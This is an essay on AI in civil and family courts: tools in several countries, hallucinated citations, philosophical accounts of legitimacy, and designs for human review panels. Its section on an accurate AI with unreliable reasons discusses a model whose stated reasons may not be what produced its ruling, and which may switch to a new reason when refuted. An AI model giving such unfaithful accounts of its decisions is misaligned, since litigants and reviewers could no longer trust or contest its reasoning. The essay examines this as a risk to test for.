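# Can human oversight panels make AI-driven civil and family court decisions legitimate?

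## How civil and family courts decide cases, and what AI does in them

Civil courts settle disputes between people, companies and public bodies, usually about money, property or contracts. Family courts deal with divorce, child support and where a child lives after the parents separate. Both have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort incoming cases, summarise what the parties file and draft rulings. Some senior judges expect courts to use AI for more than this. In November 2024 Geoffrey Vos, a senior English judge, spoke of "broadly mechanical decisions" that AI might soon make or help make, such as setting the amount of a pension or the damages for lost earnings, according to News Arena India's *AI shouldn't be used to decide even 'simple' court cases* (2026), a repost from The Conversation.

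People who favour such uses usually add that a human should stay in charge. One way to do this could be an oversight panel of two or more people with power to review AI-driven decisions or the system that makes them. A decision is legitimate if the law authorises it and people have reason to obey it. Whether a panel can make AI-driven decisions legitimate depends first on what the AI does in a case and when a human looks at the result.

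### A debt claim and a custody application

Procedure differs between countries and between US states. The two cases below follow the common pattern in American state courts.

When a card company sues a borrower for $4,000, it files a complaint setting out the debt, and someone delivers it to the borrower with a summons. The borrower then has a fixed time to reply, commonly 20 or 30 days. If the borrower doesn't reply, the company can ask for a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the defendant did not respond. For a fixed sum, a court clerk can often enter the judgment without a judge. If a judge does review the case, only the company has submitted papers, which include proof that the borrower received the summons, the account records and the calculation of the debt. The debt may be too old to sue on, but in most courts the borrower has to raise that defense and loses it by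 not replying.

A default judgment lets the company collect from the borrower's wages or bank account. A borrower who learns of it late can ask the court to set it aside, but generally must explain the missed deadline and show a defence worth hearing.

If the borrower does reply, the two sides exchange documents, and either may file a motion, a written request for a ruling. In a motion for summary judgment, one side asks the judge to decide without a trial on the ground that the parties have no real dispute about the facts. In California, the judge often publishes a tentative ruling before the hearing and may change it after hearing the parties. Under one version of the state's rule, the tentative ruling becomes the court's order if neither side gives notice that it wants to argue, which can happen when a borrower does not know how to contest it.

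The losing side can appeal. Appeal judges decide questions of law anew, without deferring to the trial judge (*de novo* review). They are much less willing to change findings of fact, and they rarely take new evidence.

A custody application also starts with a written request and notice to the other side, but then proceeds very differently from the debt claim. The court may make an early temporary order about where the child lives. It often sends the parents to a mediator, and it may ask a social worker or psychologist to report on the family. At the hearing, the judge listens to both parents and decides which arrangement serves the child's best interests. Even if one parent stays away, the judge must still consider the child's interests. Statutes list the factors the judge must consider, including the child's bond with each parent, any violence in the home and, for an older child, the child's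 own wishes. They rarely set how much weight each factor carries, which leaves the judge discretion, the power to choose among several lawful outcomes.

Because the trial judge has discretion, an appeal court considers only whether the judge applied the right law and reached a result open to a reasonable judge. It will leave in place an order that it would not have made itself. It also needs a record of the hearing. Two legal aid groups complain that courts in Los Angeles County and elsewhere keep no word-for-word record of many proceedings, which can limit appeals in custody disputes, according to *AI pilot program in L.A. County courts will help judges craft rulings*, in the Los Angeles Times. Either parent can return to court when circumstances change, but by then the child may have lived under the first order for years.

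### What a large language model does

Most of the newer court tools use a large language model, an AI system trained on text that produces summaries, answers and drafts. Developers first train the model on an enormous quantity of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, well. They then train it further on examples and ratings so that it produces useful answers. When a user types a question, the model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, picks one, adds it and repeats until the answer is complete. Legal citations are easy to imitate this way because they follow a pattern of two party names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page and a year. The prediction step doesn't include looking up the case, so a model trained on many thousands of citations can produce a new one that looks right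 for a case that may not exist.

Vendors make invented cases rarer by using software that finds real cases in a database, gives the model their text and may check the citations afterwards. It is harder to prevent the model from misdescribing a real case, as Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, a survey of US federal judges. One judge surveyed described a law clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool for its own version, which cited eleven cases, ten of them fake.

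Firm error rates are hard to find. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, cites one study in which general-purpose models answered 58 to 82 percent of case-law queries wrongly, and another in which commercial legal research tools gave wrong or unsupported answers 17 to 33 percent of the time. Those studies tested particular tools at one point in time and models have changed since, so the ranges are a poor guide to today's products. Errors still reach courts. A public database that Williams cites had logged more than 2,293 incidents of AI "hallucination", or made-up output.

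Williams also distinguishes errors in what the model wrote from omissions. A reader can catch a fabricated citation or a misquoted source by checking it against the record, but must redo the work to find a precedent or material fact that the model left out. In the debt claim, a summary that dropped the borrower's statement "I never opened this account" would give no sign that anything was missing.

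### The pressure on courts

Courts are turning to these tools partly because the same technology is adding to their work. Law360, a legal news service, reports that people without lawyers, excluding prisoners, made 62 percent more filings in US federal courts in fiscal year 2025 than in 2019. Two doctoral students, Anand Shah and Joshua Levy, found that this group's share of federal civil filings had risen to about 17 percent after staying near 11 percent for decades. By 2025, the number of docket entries in the first six months of these cases had more than doubled from its level before AI spread.

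Shah and Levy also ran 1,600 complaints from the past eight years through software that detects AI-written text. It flagged almost none from 2019 to late 2022, which suggests it raises few false alarms, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that period. It flagged 18 percent of complaints from early 2026. Levy thinks federal figures understate AI use by litigants overall, because most American litigation is in state courts, where filing is easier.

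The judges Law360 interviewed disagree about how this affects them. Judge Wilson, who sits in a Washington state court, used to see one or two motions from an unrepresented litigant, and "now they can file 10 motions in 20 minutes". Renée Marie Bumb, chief judge of the federal district court in New Jersey, has no doubt that AI has contributed to the rise in filings there, while the number of judges and staff has stayed the same. James Boasberg, chief judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., has not noticed a marked increase in such filings on his own docket, though they have doubled in his court since 2019. He finds the AI-assisted ones somewhat more coherent. It remains difficult to measure how much of the growth comes from AI.

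*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025), a comparison of courts in Brazil, China and the United States, cites an estimate that more than 75 percent of American state court claims involve at least one party without a lawyer. In China, the caseload has grown roughly thirtyfold since 1978, while the number of judges has grown threefold.

Shlomo Klapper, whose company sells an AI tool to courts, argues that hiring cannot keep pace and that every judge and staff attorney needs an "AI clerk". He has a financial interest in that conclusion, but he relies on the same arithmetic as Bumb.

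### Five degrees of involvement

"AI in court" covers tools that differ greatly in how near they come to the ruling. Five degrees of involvement separate them:

1. Screening. Software sorts cases by urgency, risk or likely defect before a judge sees them. It might flag the card company's complaint because the account records are missing.
2. Summarising. Software condenses the parties' papers, and the judge works wholly or partly from the summary.
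3. Drafting. The judge decides who wins, and software writes the order.
4. Recommending an outcome. Software proposes who should win, or how much, before the judge has decided.
5. Issuing a ruling subject to review. The software's output takes legal effect unless a human changes it or a party objects.

An AI-driven decision is a ruling whose outcome an AI system determines or recommends, whether or not a human signs it. Using AI to screen, summarise or draft does not normally make a decision AI-driven, though a tool sold for one of these purposes can end up shaping the outcome. A single product can influence decisions to different degrees, depending on what the judge asks it to do.

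### Screening and summarising

Brazil's Supreme Federal Court introduced a screening system called VICTOR in 2019. The court takes certain appeals only if they raise an issue of general importance, and VICTOR checks incoming files against 28 such issues that the court has recognised. When the match is uncertain, it returns "inconclusive". Ferrari and colleagues report that a civil servant makes the final determination in every case. Australia's family courts use a questionnaire to screen parenting cases for safety risks.

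Estonia may be moving the same way. *Towards fully digital courts with AI*, a slide presentation by Margit Lauri, an adviser in the justice ministry's courts division, describes AI checks on filings before they reach a judge. The software would check whether the lender followed responsible lending rules in consumer loan cases and collect missing information in child support cases. The slides list these checks separately from the tools in current use, so they may still be a plan.

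The Michigan Supreme Court uses Learned Hand, the tool that Klapper's company makes, to review applications for permission to appeal in civil and criminal cases. A court spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that the court started using it in the summer of 2025. "Review" could mean summarizing an application for the justices or suggesting whether to grant it, and the difference matters because a refusal ends the case.

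There are many examples of courts using AI only to summarise, and they are less contentious. Brazil's Supreme Federal Court has a tool called MARIA that writes summaries and headnotes for the justices to edit and approve. CalMatters, a news organisation, reports that research attorneys in civil and probate cases in Riverside County, California, use software called Learned Hand mainly to draft memos for judges, under a $10,000 agreement. These memos go further than summaries because they help judges reach decisions, but attorneys already wrote them before they had the software.

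### Drafting and recommending

Germany has the clearest example of AI used only to draft a decision the judge has already made. The Frankfurt District Court has tested a system named Frauke on air passengers' claims against airlines, which tend to be very similar. Frauke analyses earlier cases and prepares blocks of judgment text. News Arena India reports that judges assemble the final judgment from these blocks after they have ruled, so the court saves typing time. Rio de Janeiro's state court has gone further with ASSIS, a generative assistant that produces draft decisions from the case file and existing case law when a judge asks for one. If the judge asks before deciding the case, the draft is a recommendation on how to rule.

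The Los Angeles County Superior Court, one of the largest court systems in the United States, began piloting an AI tool called Learned Hand with half a dozen civil judges in February 2026. The tool combines language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. It condenses hundreds of pages of motions, uses samples of a judge's writing to match their style, and can draft a tentative ruling. The contract, worth about $314,000 and running into early 2027, is mainly for use on civil motions, including summary judgment and the approval of class-action settlements. It also sets out a path to testing the tool in the criminal, family and probate divisions. Officials would not tell CalMatters in detail how they will judge whether the tool is safe enough for family or criminal courts.

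Court officials told the Los Angeles Times that judges must "review and edit the draft before adopting tentative rulings". But a spokesperson told CalMatters that the court tests the tool only outside live cases, on motions that judges have already decided, and is months or years from putting such a tool into use. The review rule may describe how the court plans to handle drafts later, or what some judges already do, since the contract permits testing on live cases. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts both refused to say whether plaintiffs know about tests on their cases.

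Parties may not learn of it afterwards either, because the two courts' policies require disclosure only for documents written entirely by generative AI. A judge who edits the draft, as the Los Angeles rule requires, does not have to disclose the use of AI. Klapper says the software checks every sentence of a draft order against its sources and gives judges links to them. The company says it tests for accuracy and bias, but it had not published results at the time of CalMatters' report.

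The American Arbitration Association, a private body that runs arbitrations, describes its "AI arbitrator" more openly as a system that proposes outcomes. According to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, the parties submit claims and evidence and confirm that the system has summarised them accurately. The system then analyses the evidence, applies the law and drafts a proposed award with references to the record. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it where needed and issues the award. Letting the parties correct the summary first is a safeguard against omissions, and none of the accounts of Learned Hand mentions an equivalent.

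The association opened the service in November 2025 for two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone. Its developers trained the system on the association's past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples, according to *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*. The service had not produced an award by March 2026, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so there is no evidence yet of how well its human review works. It is also a weak precedent for courts, because both sides must agree to use it and either can insist on an ordinary arbitrator, while the borrower in the debt claim did not agree to the court or its software.

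Higher courts in China supervise lower ones partly through AI recommendations. Judges can upload a complaint or hearing record to the Same Type Case Reference system, which finds similar cases, suggests outcomes and, in some provinces, drafts the judgment. Ferrari and colleagues describe a newer national model, FaXin, which the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024. Citing a forthcoming manuscript by other scholars, they report that the system alerts supervisors when a judge's decision departs from its recommendation, and that these departures feed into the judge's performance review. If that is accurate, judges can still reject a recommendation, but doing so counts against them.

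Taiwan has piloted a tool that drafts complete rulings, including the verdict, which a judge may approve with or without changes. It covers drink-driving and fraud cases, which are criminal. None of these accounts describes a comparable system for custody decisions. The closest is the family-court testing anticipated in the Los Angeles contract.

### Estonia and the "robot judge"

Estonia has a reputation as the country where a machine already decides small claims. The story comes from a March 2019 *Wired* article. Others repeated it, including the World Economic Forum in *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019). According to the story, the justice ministry had asked the country's chief data officer to design a robot judge for small claims.

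In *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), the Estonian Ministry of Justice called the *Wired* article about a robot judge misleading and wrote that the public sector had never had such a project, "or even an ambition". The ministry did announce in the same statement a plan to automate the payment order, a fast procedure for money claims. That procedure is older than the robot-judge story. Kai Härmand, an Estonian judge, writes in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023) that semi-automatic processing of small claims dates from 2006.

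By March 2026, Estonia's payment order had become the closest known example of a court system that issues rulings by machine. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the procedure. A creditor applies online for up to €8,000. Algorithms prepare an order from the information the parties supply, and the system issues it automatically. The creditor can enforce the order like a judgment. Court staff still handle some tasks, such as deciding whether the court has jurisdiction and ensuring that the debtor receives the documents. Parties learn that their case is on a fast track, but the official description does not expressly mention that the initial decision is semi-automatic.

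The Institute refers to algorithms and does not mention a language model. The procedure works only when the debtor raises no substantial objection, and neither a person nor a machine weighs evidence. The order therefore resembles a default judgment more than a judge's reasoned decision.

Estonia's courts have since found that limit to be serious. ERR News, in *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, reports that judges agreed to stop handling consumer loans this way for the time being. Estonian law requires the court to check whether a lender acted responsibly, and the payment order procedure leaves no room for that check. Härmand, who heads the civil division of the Harju court, said the courts were "just creating more debtors". Külli Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, reports 31,120 payment order matters in 2025, down 34.3 percent from the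 year before, compared with 37,538 other civil matters. The courts' refusal of loan cases may account for much of the fall, though the counts alone are not proof.

This episode is relevant to the proposal to hand "simple" cases to machines. Judges withdrew small consumer debts from automation because the law required someone to ask how the loan came about, even though these had looked like the simplest cases a court has. The responsible-lending checks in Lauri's slides would have AI ask that question.

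Reports of fully automated judging also come from China. In Hangzhou, a system called Xiao Zhi, in use since 2019, reportedly heard and resolved one case in under 30 minutes, and some authors write that it can decide e-commerce, product liability and copyright disputes. Ferrari and colleagues take these claims from press reports and other scholars, and add that outsiders cannot tell how many Chinese decisions AI assists or whether litigants can refuse it. Apart from these reports, the accounts of Brazil, China, Germany, Estonia and the United States describe no court where a language model issues rulings in contested civil or family cases and humans review them only afterwards, though one may exist without publicity.

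### What US federal judges report

Official projects account for only part of the AI use in courts, since a judge can use a chatbot without telling anyone. In December 2025, Jaitley and colleagues emailed a survey to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges, and 112 (22.3 percent) replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one of the AI tools listed in the survey for their judicial work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily.

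| Use of AI in their own work | Share of 110 judges |
|---|---|
| Legal research | 30.0% |
| Reviewing documents | 15.5% |
| Informing decisions | 4.5% |
| Editing documents filed in cases, such as orders | 2.7% |
| Drafting documents filed in cases | 1.8% |
| Making decisions | 1.8% |

The last two rows represent two judges each. The questionnaire listed "make decisions" without explanation, so the two judges who chose it may have meant anything from asking a chatbot who should win to something far more modest. The low figures are also unreliable because fifteen judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work" after reporting on an earlier question that they used particular tools at least rarely. Judges who feel uneasy about their AI use may have been less willing to respond.

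How judges' staff use AI is even less certain. About a quarter of respondents had no official policy on AI for their staff, and some did not know whether their clerks used it. A judge can therefore receive a clerk's draft with an outcome proposed by AI and believe that a person worked it out.

Federal judges also hear few ordinary consumer debt claims and almost no custody cases. The survey is good evidence that AI-driven decisions were rare in federal courts at the end of 2025, but weak evidence about state courts, where most people would encounter such decisions. Law360 reports that judges and court staff around the country have begun to try AI on debt collection matters, and a separate study focuses on default judgments in Los Angeles.

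### Where the definition is hard to apply

Whether a ruling is AI-driven depends on where the outcome came from, not on how careful the judge was or how much of the AI's draft the judge changed. If the judge read the motions in the card company's case, decided that the company should win and then asked the software to write that up, as Frauke's users do, the ruling is not AI-driven. If the software read the motions first and proposed that the company should win, and the judge agreed, the ruling is AI-driven, even if the judge checked every citation and would have reached the same result alone.

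An advisory committee of the New York court system has concluded that a judge may delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, Williams reports. The two are hard to separate, because a ruling has to state who won. Software that drafts a ruling directly from the parties' motions must pick a winner, so it recommends an outcome even if the court calls it a drafting aid.

The amount of editing is a poor test for the same reason. A judge in Los Angeles who corrects only a comma has arguably reviewed and edited the draft, while another may rewrite every sentence but keep the proposed result. Outsiders cannot tell these judges apart, or tell either from a judge who decided before seeing the draft, unless the court records when the judge reached a view and when the draft arrived.

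If a screening tool only changes the order in which a judge reads the files, and the judge still reads them all, the rulings are not AI-driven. But if a court refuses permission to appeal in every case the tool marks as weak, and no judge opens those files, the tool has determined the outcome of those cases. The appeals it passes on still reach a judge in the ordinary way, so the same tool produces AI-driven decisions for some litigants and ordinary ones for others. A civil servant confirms VICTOR's results, but if they only glance at the label instead of looking at the file, the refusals that follow are AI-driven in practice.

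This definition of an AI-driven decision does not cover delay. If a screening tool gives a custody application the lowest priority, the application may wait for months while a temporary order stays in force and the child settles into one home. No court has ruled on anything in that time, so a panel has no AI-driven decision to review. But the delay may still strongly affect a judge's later decision about which arrangement is best for the child.

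## What makes a court ruling legitimate

"Legitimate" has three senses, and human review might make an AI-driven ruling legitimate in one sense but not in another.

### Three kinds of legitimacy

A ruling has legal legitimacy if the law authorises it, which usually means the right court made it by the right procedure. It has moral legitimacy if it deserves obedience, so that even the losing side has a good reason to comply besides fear of the consequences. It has perceived legitimacy if the parties or the public believe it deserves obedience.

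A default judgment on a debt that was too old to sue on can have only legal legitimacy. The judgment is valid, but the borrower may never have known about the defence that would have won the case. A borrower who later learns of it has no reason to think the result fair and arguably little moral reason to pay.

A ruling can also be morally legitimate without being legally valid or seen as fair. Suppose a judge listens carefully to both parents and chooses the home that suits the child best, but the law gives the case to another state's courts, so the order has no legal force. Each parent may think the judge favoured the other. They would still have a good reason to follow the order, because it is best for the child.

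A fake court document is the clearest example of something with only perceived legitimacy. US law forbids debt collectors from sending papers that imitate court documents. A borrower who receives one may believe it and pay, even though no court has ruled and the debt may not exist.

The three kinds affect one another in practice. In *Chief Justice Robots*, Volokh (2019) argues that courts should in principle accept AI judges that perform well enough. He concedes that public refusal to accept them, even if irrational, may be reason enough to reject them. He also thinks most federal AI judges would need a constitutional amendment, because the US Constitution assumes human judges by requiring them to take oaths and receive salaries. Paar (2026) expects a larger change, because accommodating AI judges would mean rethinking both law and the judiciary's role in a democracy.

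People often state their view of AI judges as a moral principle. Village Magazine, an Irish periodical, reports a discussion in which one participant contrasted a cheap AI tool for a £500 dispute over a used car with a decision to take someone's children into care. The article quotes the remark, "We want a decision, as a matter of principle, made by a human being". Such remarks are evidence of perceived legitimacy. Whether the principle is right is a question of moral legitimacy, to which legal scholars have given at least four answers.

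### A chance to persuade the decider

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argues that what sets a court apart is that it guarantees the people in dispute an opportunity to present proofs and reasoned arguments. A judge at a livestock fair can be impartial and hold public office, but the decision would not usually be called a court ruling because the judge may listen to the owners but has no duty to.

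Fuller's first premise is that parties take part in a court's decision only by presenting proofs and arguments. His second is that this participation is meaningless unless the judge has to consider what they present and reach a result that can be rationally defended. Voting is different, because a vote counts even if the voter paid no attention to the campaign and can't defend the choice. Fuller calls a court proceeding "a farce" if the decision makes no pretence of being rational.

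He was defining adjudication, but his definition leads fairly directly to a conclusion about legitimacy. The losing side has reason to accept a ruling if it was guaranteed a chance to put its case to someone with a duty to consider it, and if the court can defend the result on general grounds. A borrower who received the summons and ignored it had that chance, but one whose summons went to an old address did not, even if the debt was genuine.

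The strongest objection is that a hearing is only a means to a correct ruling. Volokh sees the judge's oath and sense of responsibility this way, and a borrower whom the court heard at length but wrongly ordered to pay might see hearings the same way. Part of the reply is that Fuller also tests the result, since a ruling that nobody can defend fails his second premise. The rest draws on his point that someone who says "give me that, I have a right to it" is appealing to a principle, unlike someone who begs or threatens. A natural extension is that the court owes such a person an answer based on that principle, whoever turns out to be correct.

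Fuller recognised that the more "polycentric" a dispute is, the less a hearing can justify its outcome. In a polycentric problem, each part of the solution changes all the others. His example is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. If one museum gets the Renoir, it may want the Cézanne less and the Bellows more, so the two sides have no clear issue to argue about. Custody is partly polycentric, because the choice of home affects the child's school, the parents' working hours and time with brothers and sisters, and each of these affects the choice of home. Fuller thought that almost every case had polycentric elements and that the question was when they came to dominate.

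### Judging the opinion without knowing its author

Volokh focuses on what a court produces. He proposes a contest named after John Henry, the folk hero who raced a steam drill. A program and, say, ten average human performers carry out the same ten tasks. A panel of experts, such as retired judges for court opinions, then rates the results without knowing which came from the program. The program passes if it does at least as well as the average human it would replace, meaning the average trial judge for a trial court or the average serious candidate for the Supreme Court.

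The experts have to decide whether an opinion persuades them that its result is right, not just whether they admire its craft. Volokh uses persuasion as the measure because experts often disagree about which answer is correct. He proposes a different test for questions of fact. The program and several experienced judges would study recorded testimony and documents from cases where the organisers already know the truth. To pass, the program would have to find the truth at least as often as the judges.

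His argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A judge's oath, character and method of reasoning matter as means to sound rulings.
2. The best available measure of a sound ruling is whether expert evaluators who don't know its author find it persuasive.
3. A program could one day persuade them at least as often as the average judge does.
4. If such a program is also secure against hacking, courts should in principle accept it as a judge.

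In 2019, Volokh left open whether the third premise would ever come true. Some courts, including the one in Los Angeles, are now testing software that drafts rulings, but fluent drafts aren't enough to establish the premise without a blind comparison.

The second premise is the most open to objection, because a program designed to persuade might learn to win readers over with bad arguments. Volokh replies that retired judges have spent decades resisting trained persuaders, and that nobody can reasonably ask more of an opinion than that such readers accept it over the alternatives. This is a fair answer for the arguments an opinion contains, but a weaker one for what it omits, since readers can't see omissions in the text. A sound version of the contest would therefore have to give the evaluators the case file and time to read it.

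### A judge who could be judged

*Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, 2019) argues that AI should not replace human judges, even if it won every such contest. The paper holds that judgment in a democracy should be role-reversible, meaning that the person judging could have been the person judged. A judge or juror in that position can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the judgment becomes a form of self-rule. AI does not meet this condition, the paper argues, because it is never exposed to the process or effects of its own decisions.

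In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) accepts that role-reversibility is necessary while humans do the judging. But he argues that it is a means to other ends, which AI judges may achieve without it. For instance, people might want judges to live under their own rulings because a judge who is exempt from them could grow careless or cruel. Exemption would not corrupt a program in this way, so testing it for harsh results might protect people just as well.

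Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) offer a possible reply in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*. They argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that no one could automate mercy even in principle. Volokh had already disputed this kind of claim, arguing that if evaluators can recognise compassionate judgments, they can test for them, and that it doesn't matter whether the author of a judgment feels compassion.

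The mercy argument grew out of criminal justice, and its main example is the criminal jury. It is somewhat weaker in civil and family cases. A judge in a debt claim has little lawful room to be merciful about whether the money is due, and a judge in a custody case must put the child's interests ahead of sympathy for a parent. The basic idea of role-reversal also fits some of these cases better than others. A salaried judge is unlikely ever to be sued over a $4,000 credit card balance, but may well go through a divorce.

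### Whether anyone is owed a human decider

Aziz Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, doubts that people have a right to have a human decide their case. European law has adopted the idea in its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and he sees American law moving the same way, although no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. According to the summary of his argument in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, such a right needs a moral justification, and Huq finds each possible one inadequate. He suggests that people should insist on a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

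The strength of an argument of this form depends on its list of candidates and its account of what humans do well. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the common claim that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be better. They argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, and that the claim overlooks how complex both human and machine decisions are.

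Huq's conclusion allows the reply that if a machine handles those considerations badly in custody cases, a human makes the better decision, so a right to better decisions would favour the human. This answers the objection, but only by making "better" cover a great deal. Someone still has to decide whether a ruling that comes a year sooner, after a less sympathetic hearing, is better or worse for a parent.

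Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, similarly concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed to serve any of its purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency in other ways, because putting humans "in the loop" can no longer achieve this alone. This argument directly challenges oversight panels, which put humans in the loop.

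In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Such a right would give people a chance to argue, which is what Fuller cared about, but it need not entitle them to a human at the first stage.

### Two judgments with the same words

Suppose a credit card company sues a woman over a debt, and she says she never opened the account. A judge reads the file and writes a two-page ruling for the company. Now suppose an AI model receives the same file and produces the same ruling, word for word.

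In *Chief Justice John Roberts is a Robot*, Kerr and Mathen (2014) imagined people discovering that the Chief Justice of the United States was a robot, and asked whether it mattered that an artificial judge had made landmark decisions.

On Volokh's reading of American constitutions, only the judge's version is a valid judgment, so the two versions differ in legal legitimacy. They may also differ in perceived legitimacy once readers learn who wrote them, a possibility researchers have tested in experiments on perceived fairness. It is harder to say whether the borrower has less moral reason to obey the model's version.

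Volokh would treat the judge's text and the model's alike, since anyone persuaded by one should be persuaded by the other. But a court can learn little about the author from a single match. Volokh's contest covers many tasks, and a model that equals a judge on one may fail on the next nine. He would have reason to trust the model's judgment only if the model had already passed the contest.

Kerr and Mathen, whom Volokh quotes, think that genuinely following a rule takes more than producing the right output. In their view, a person learns what a rule means by growing up among people who use it, and values following it. Volokh responds by imagining two machines, Judge Hal, which applies programmed legal rules, and Judge Robby, which generates millions of possible opinions and screens them against binding precedents. If expert evaluators found Robby's opinions more consistent with the rules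 than Hal's, Volokh would choose Robby. When a judge and a model produce identical judgments, any fault Kerr and Mathen find in the model's text is also in the judge's, so their objection must concern how the text was produced.

Fuller's account also depends on what happened before anyone wrote the judgment. Suppose both versions contain the sentence "The court has considered the defendant's evidence." The sentence is true if the judge read the borrower's denial and weighed it. It is false if software summarised the file for the model and left out the denial, but it could also be false if a judge only skimmed the file. Fuller's premises therefore favour whichever decider attended to what the borrower said, which isn't automatically the human. It remains open whether processing a text counts as attending to it.

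For Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, a judge's ruling differs from an AI's regardless of wording, because only the judge could have been in the borrower's position. Under Huq's standard, human authorship alone is no reason to prefer the judge's ruling.

### An accurate AI with unreliable reasons

The second test concerns an AI that errs less often than judges. Imagine that judges wrongly decide 8 in 100 contested debt claims and a model wrongly decides 3, and that the court knows this because the truth later came out. The model's opinions are clear and convincing, but its stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its results.

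Volokh asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support its result, not that it explain why it reached that result. The actual cause of the result may be a series of mathematical operations that mean nothing to a human reader. He thinks human judges are in much the same position, because people often can't tell why they believed one witness over another and construct an explanation afterwards. He also cites evidence that judges' emotional reactions to litigants often influence their decisions, even where the law doesn't allow it.

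The comparison is less convincing once somebody challenges the ruling. Suppose the opinion relies on a signature, and the borrower proves that the signature is someone else's. The result should change if the signature was the reason for the ruling. Otherwise, the model may find for the company again and give a new reason, and the borrower could keep refuting reasons without addressing what decided her case. Human judges can do this too, but the parties can accuse them of bad faith.

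For Fuller, this would be a serious failure even at 3 errors in 100, because her arguments would not influence the decision. *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024), an article in a Canadian law journal, makes a related objection to judging AI by its output. A program may predict rulings accurately from patterns in wording without relying on the reasons that make a decision valid.

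A court could test for part of this problem. Volokh suggests checking an AI judge for prejudice by giving it the same case twice, with a witness's race or sex changed, and making sure it retains nothing from the first run. The same method could show whether arguments affect the outcome. The court would remove the borrower's proof about the signature, run the case again and see whether the result changed. If removing strong arguments never changed the result, the printed reasons would not be what decided the case. Passing this test would not prove that the printed reasons were the real ones, but it would show that parties could affect the outcome by arguing.

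Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument holds even if machines produce better results by every measure, so the model's accuracy does not affect it. In this example, following their view would lead to five more wrong rulings in every hundred, and a defender would have to justify that to the people who receive them.

Huq's standard seems to favour the model, but the average error rate doesn't show who the errors affect. The model's three errors might all fall on borrowers who write poor English, while the judges' eight fall on both sides. The comparison also needs cases with an answer that someone can later verify. A court may eventually learn who opened an account, but it will rarely learn whether a child would have done better in the other home. Nobody could therefore say with much confidence that a model errs less often than judges in custody cases.

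### What a human reviewer would have to do

On Fuller's account, the reviewer would have to read the borrower's own reply, or hear her, and have the power to change the result because of it. Reading the AI's draft and checking its citations would not be enough, because the draft contains only the model's version of the parties' arguments. The reviewer would also need enough time. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), a post on the Australian public law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada for software to recommend rulings on unemployment benefit claims from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling. The stated aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes, and a referee could hardly go through a contested hearing in that time.

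Volokh would have humans mostly review the system rather than individual rulings. An expert panel would evaluate a program before a court gave it authority, much as a law firm assesses an associate before making them a partner and then stops checking every brief. Until then, humans should review the program's drafts case by case, but they would have to show that their edits improve the rulings. Volokh proposes a test for deciding when to stop editing lawyers' briefs, and it would also work for rulings. Evaluators would compare the program's unedited work with human-edited versions, without knowing which was which. If they found no measurable difference, the editing might no longer be worthwhile.

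Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's premises support fresh review, in which a human decides the whole matter anew, as appeal judges do with questions of law. If the reviewer only confirms that the AI's answer is reasonable, the judgment still comes from something that could never be a party to a case. The two also see the jury as the model of role-reversal, which suggests that ordinary citizens who might themselves owe money or lose a custody dispute would be better reviewers than software specialists.

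Huq's standard would require human review only where it improves decisions. A court would have to compare rulings made with and without review, counting delay and cost as well as errors. If reviewers corrected few of the AI's mistakes and overturned many of its sound rulings, a right to better decisions would be a reason to remove the reviewers.

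## What an oversight panel is, and the argument that it is enough

An oversight panel might approve each ruling before the court issues it, hear appeals from people who object, or check a sample of finished rulings. These are all case-level review, because the panel looks at individual rulings. A panel could instead provide system-level oversight by deciding which AI tools a court uses, how it tests them and when it withdraws them.

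### Four forms of panel

Courts could vary the details, but the table shows a likely design for each form.

| Form | What the panel sees | Time it has | Does it hear the parties? | What it can overturn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval panel | The AI's draft and, if the court supplies them, the parties' papers | Minutes per case | Rarely | Any part of the draft, before it takes effect |
| Appeal panel | The ruling, the parties' papers and the objections | Hours per case | Yes, at least in writing | The whole ruling on fresh review, otherwise only serious errors |
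| Audit panel | A sample of issued rulings and their files | Whatever the size of the sample allows | No | Usually nothing, though it can report faults |
| Governing board | Test results, contracts and reports of failures | Weeks or months per tool | No | The court's use of a tool, but no ruling |

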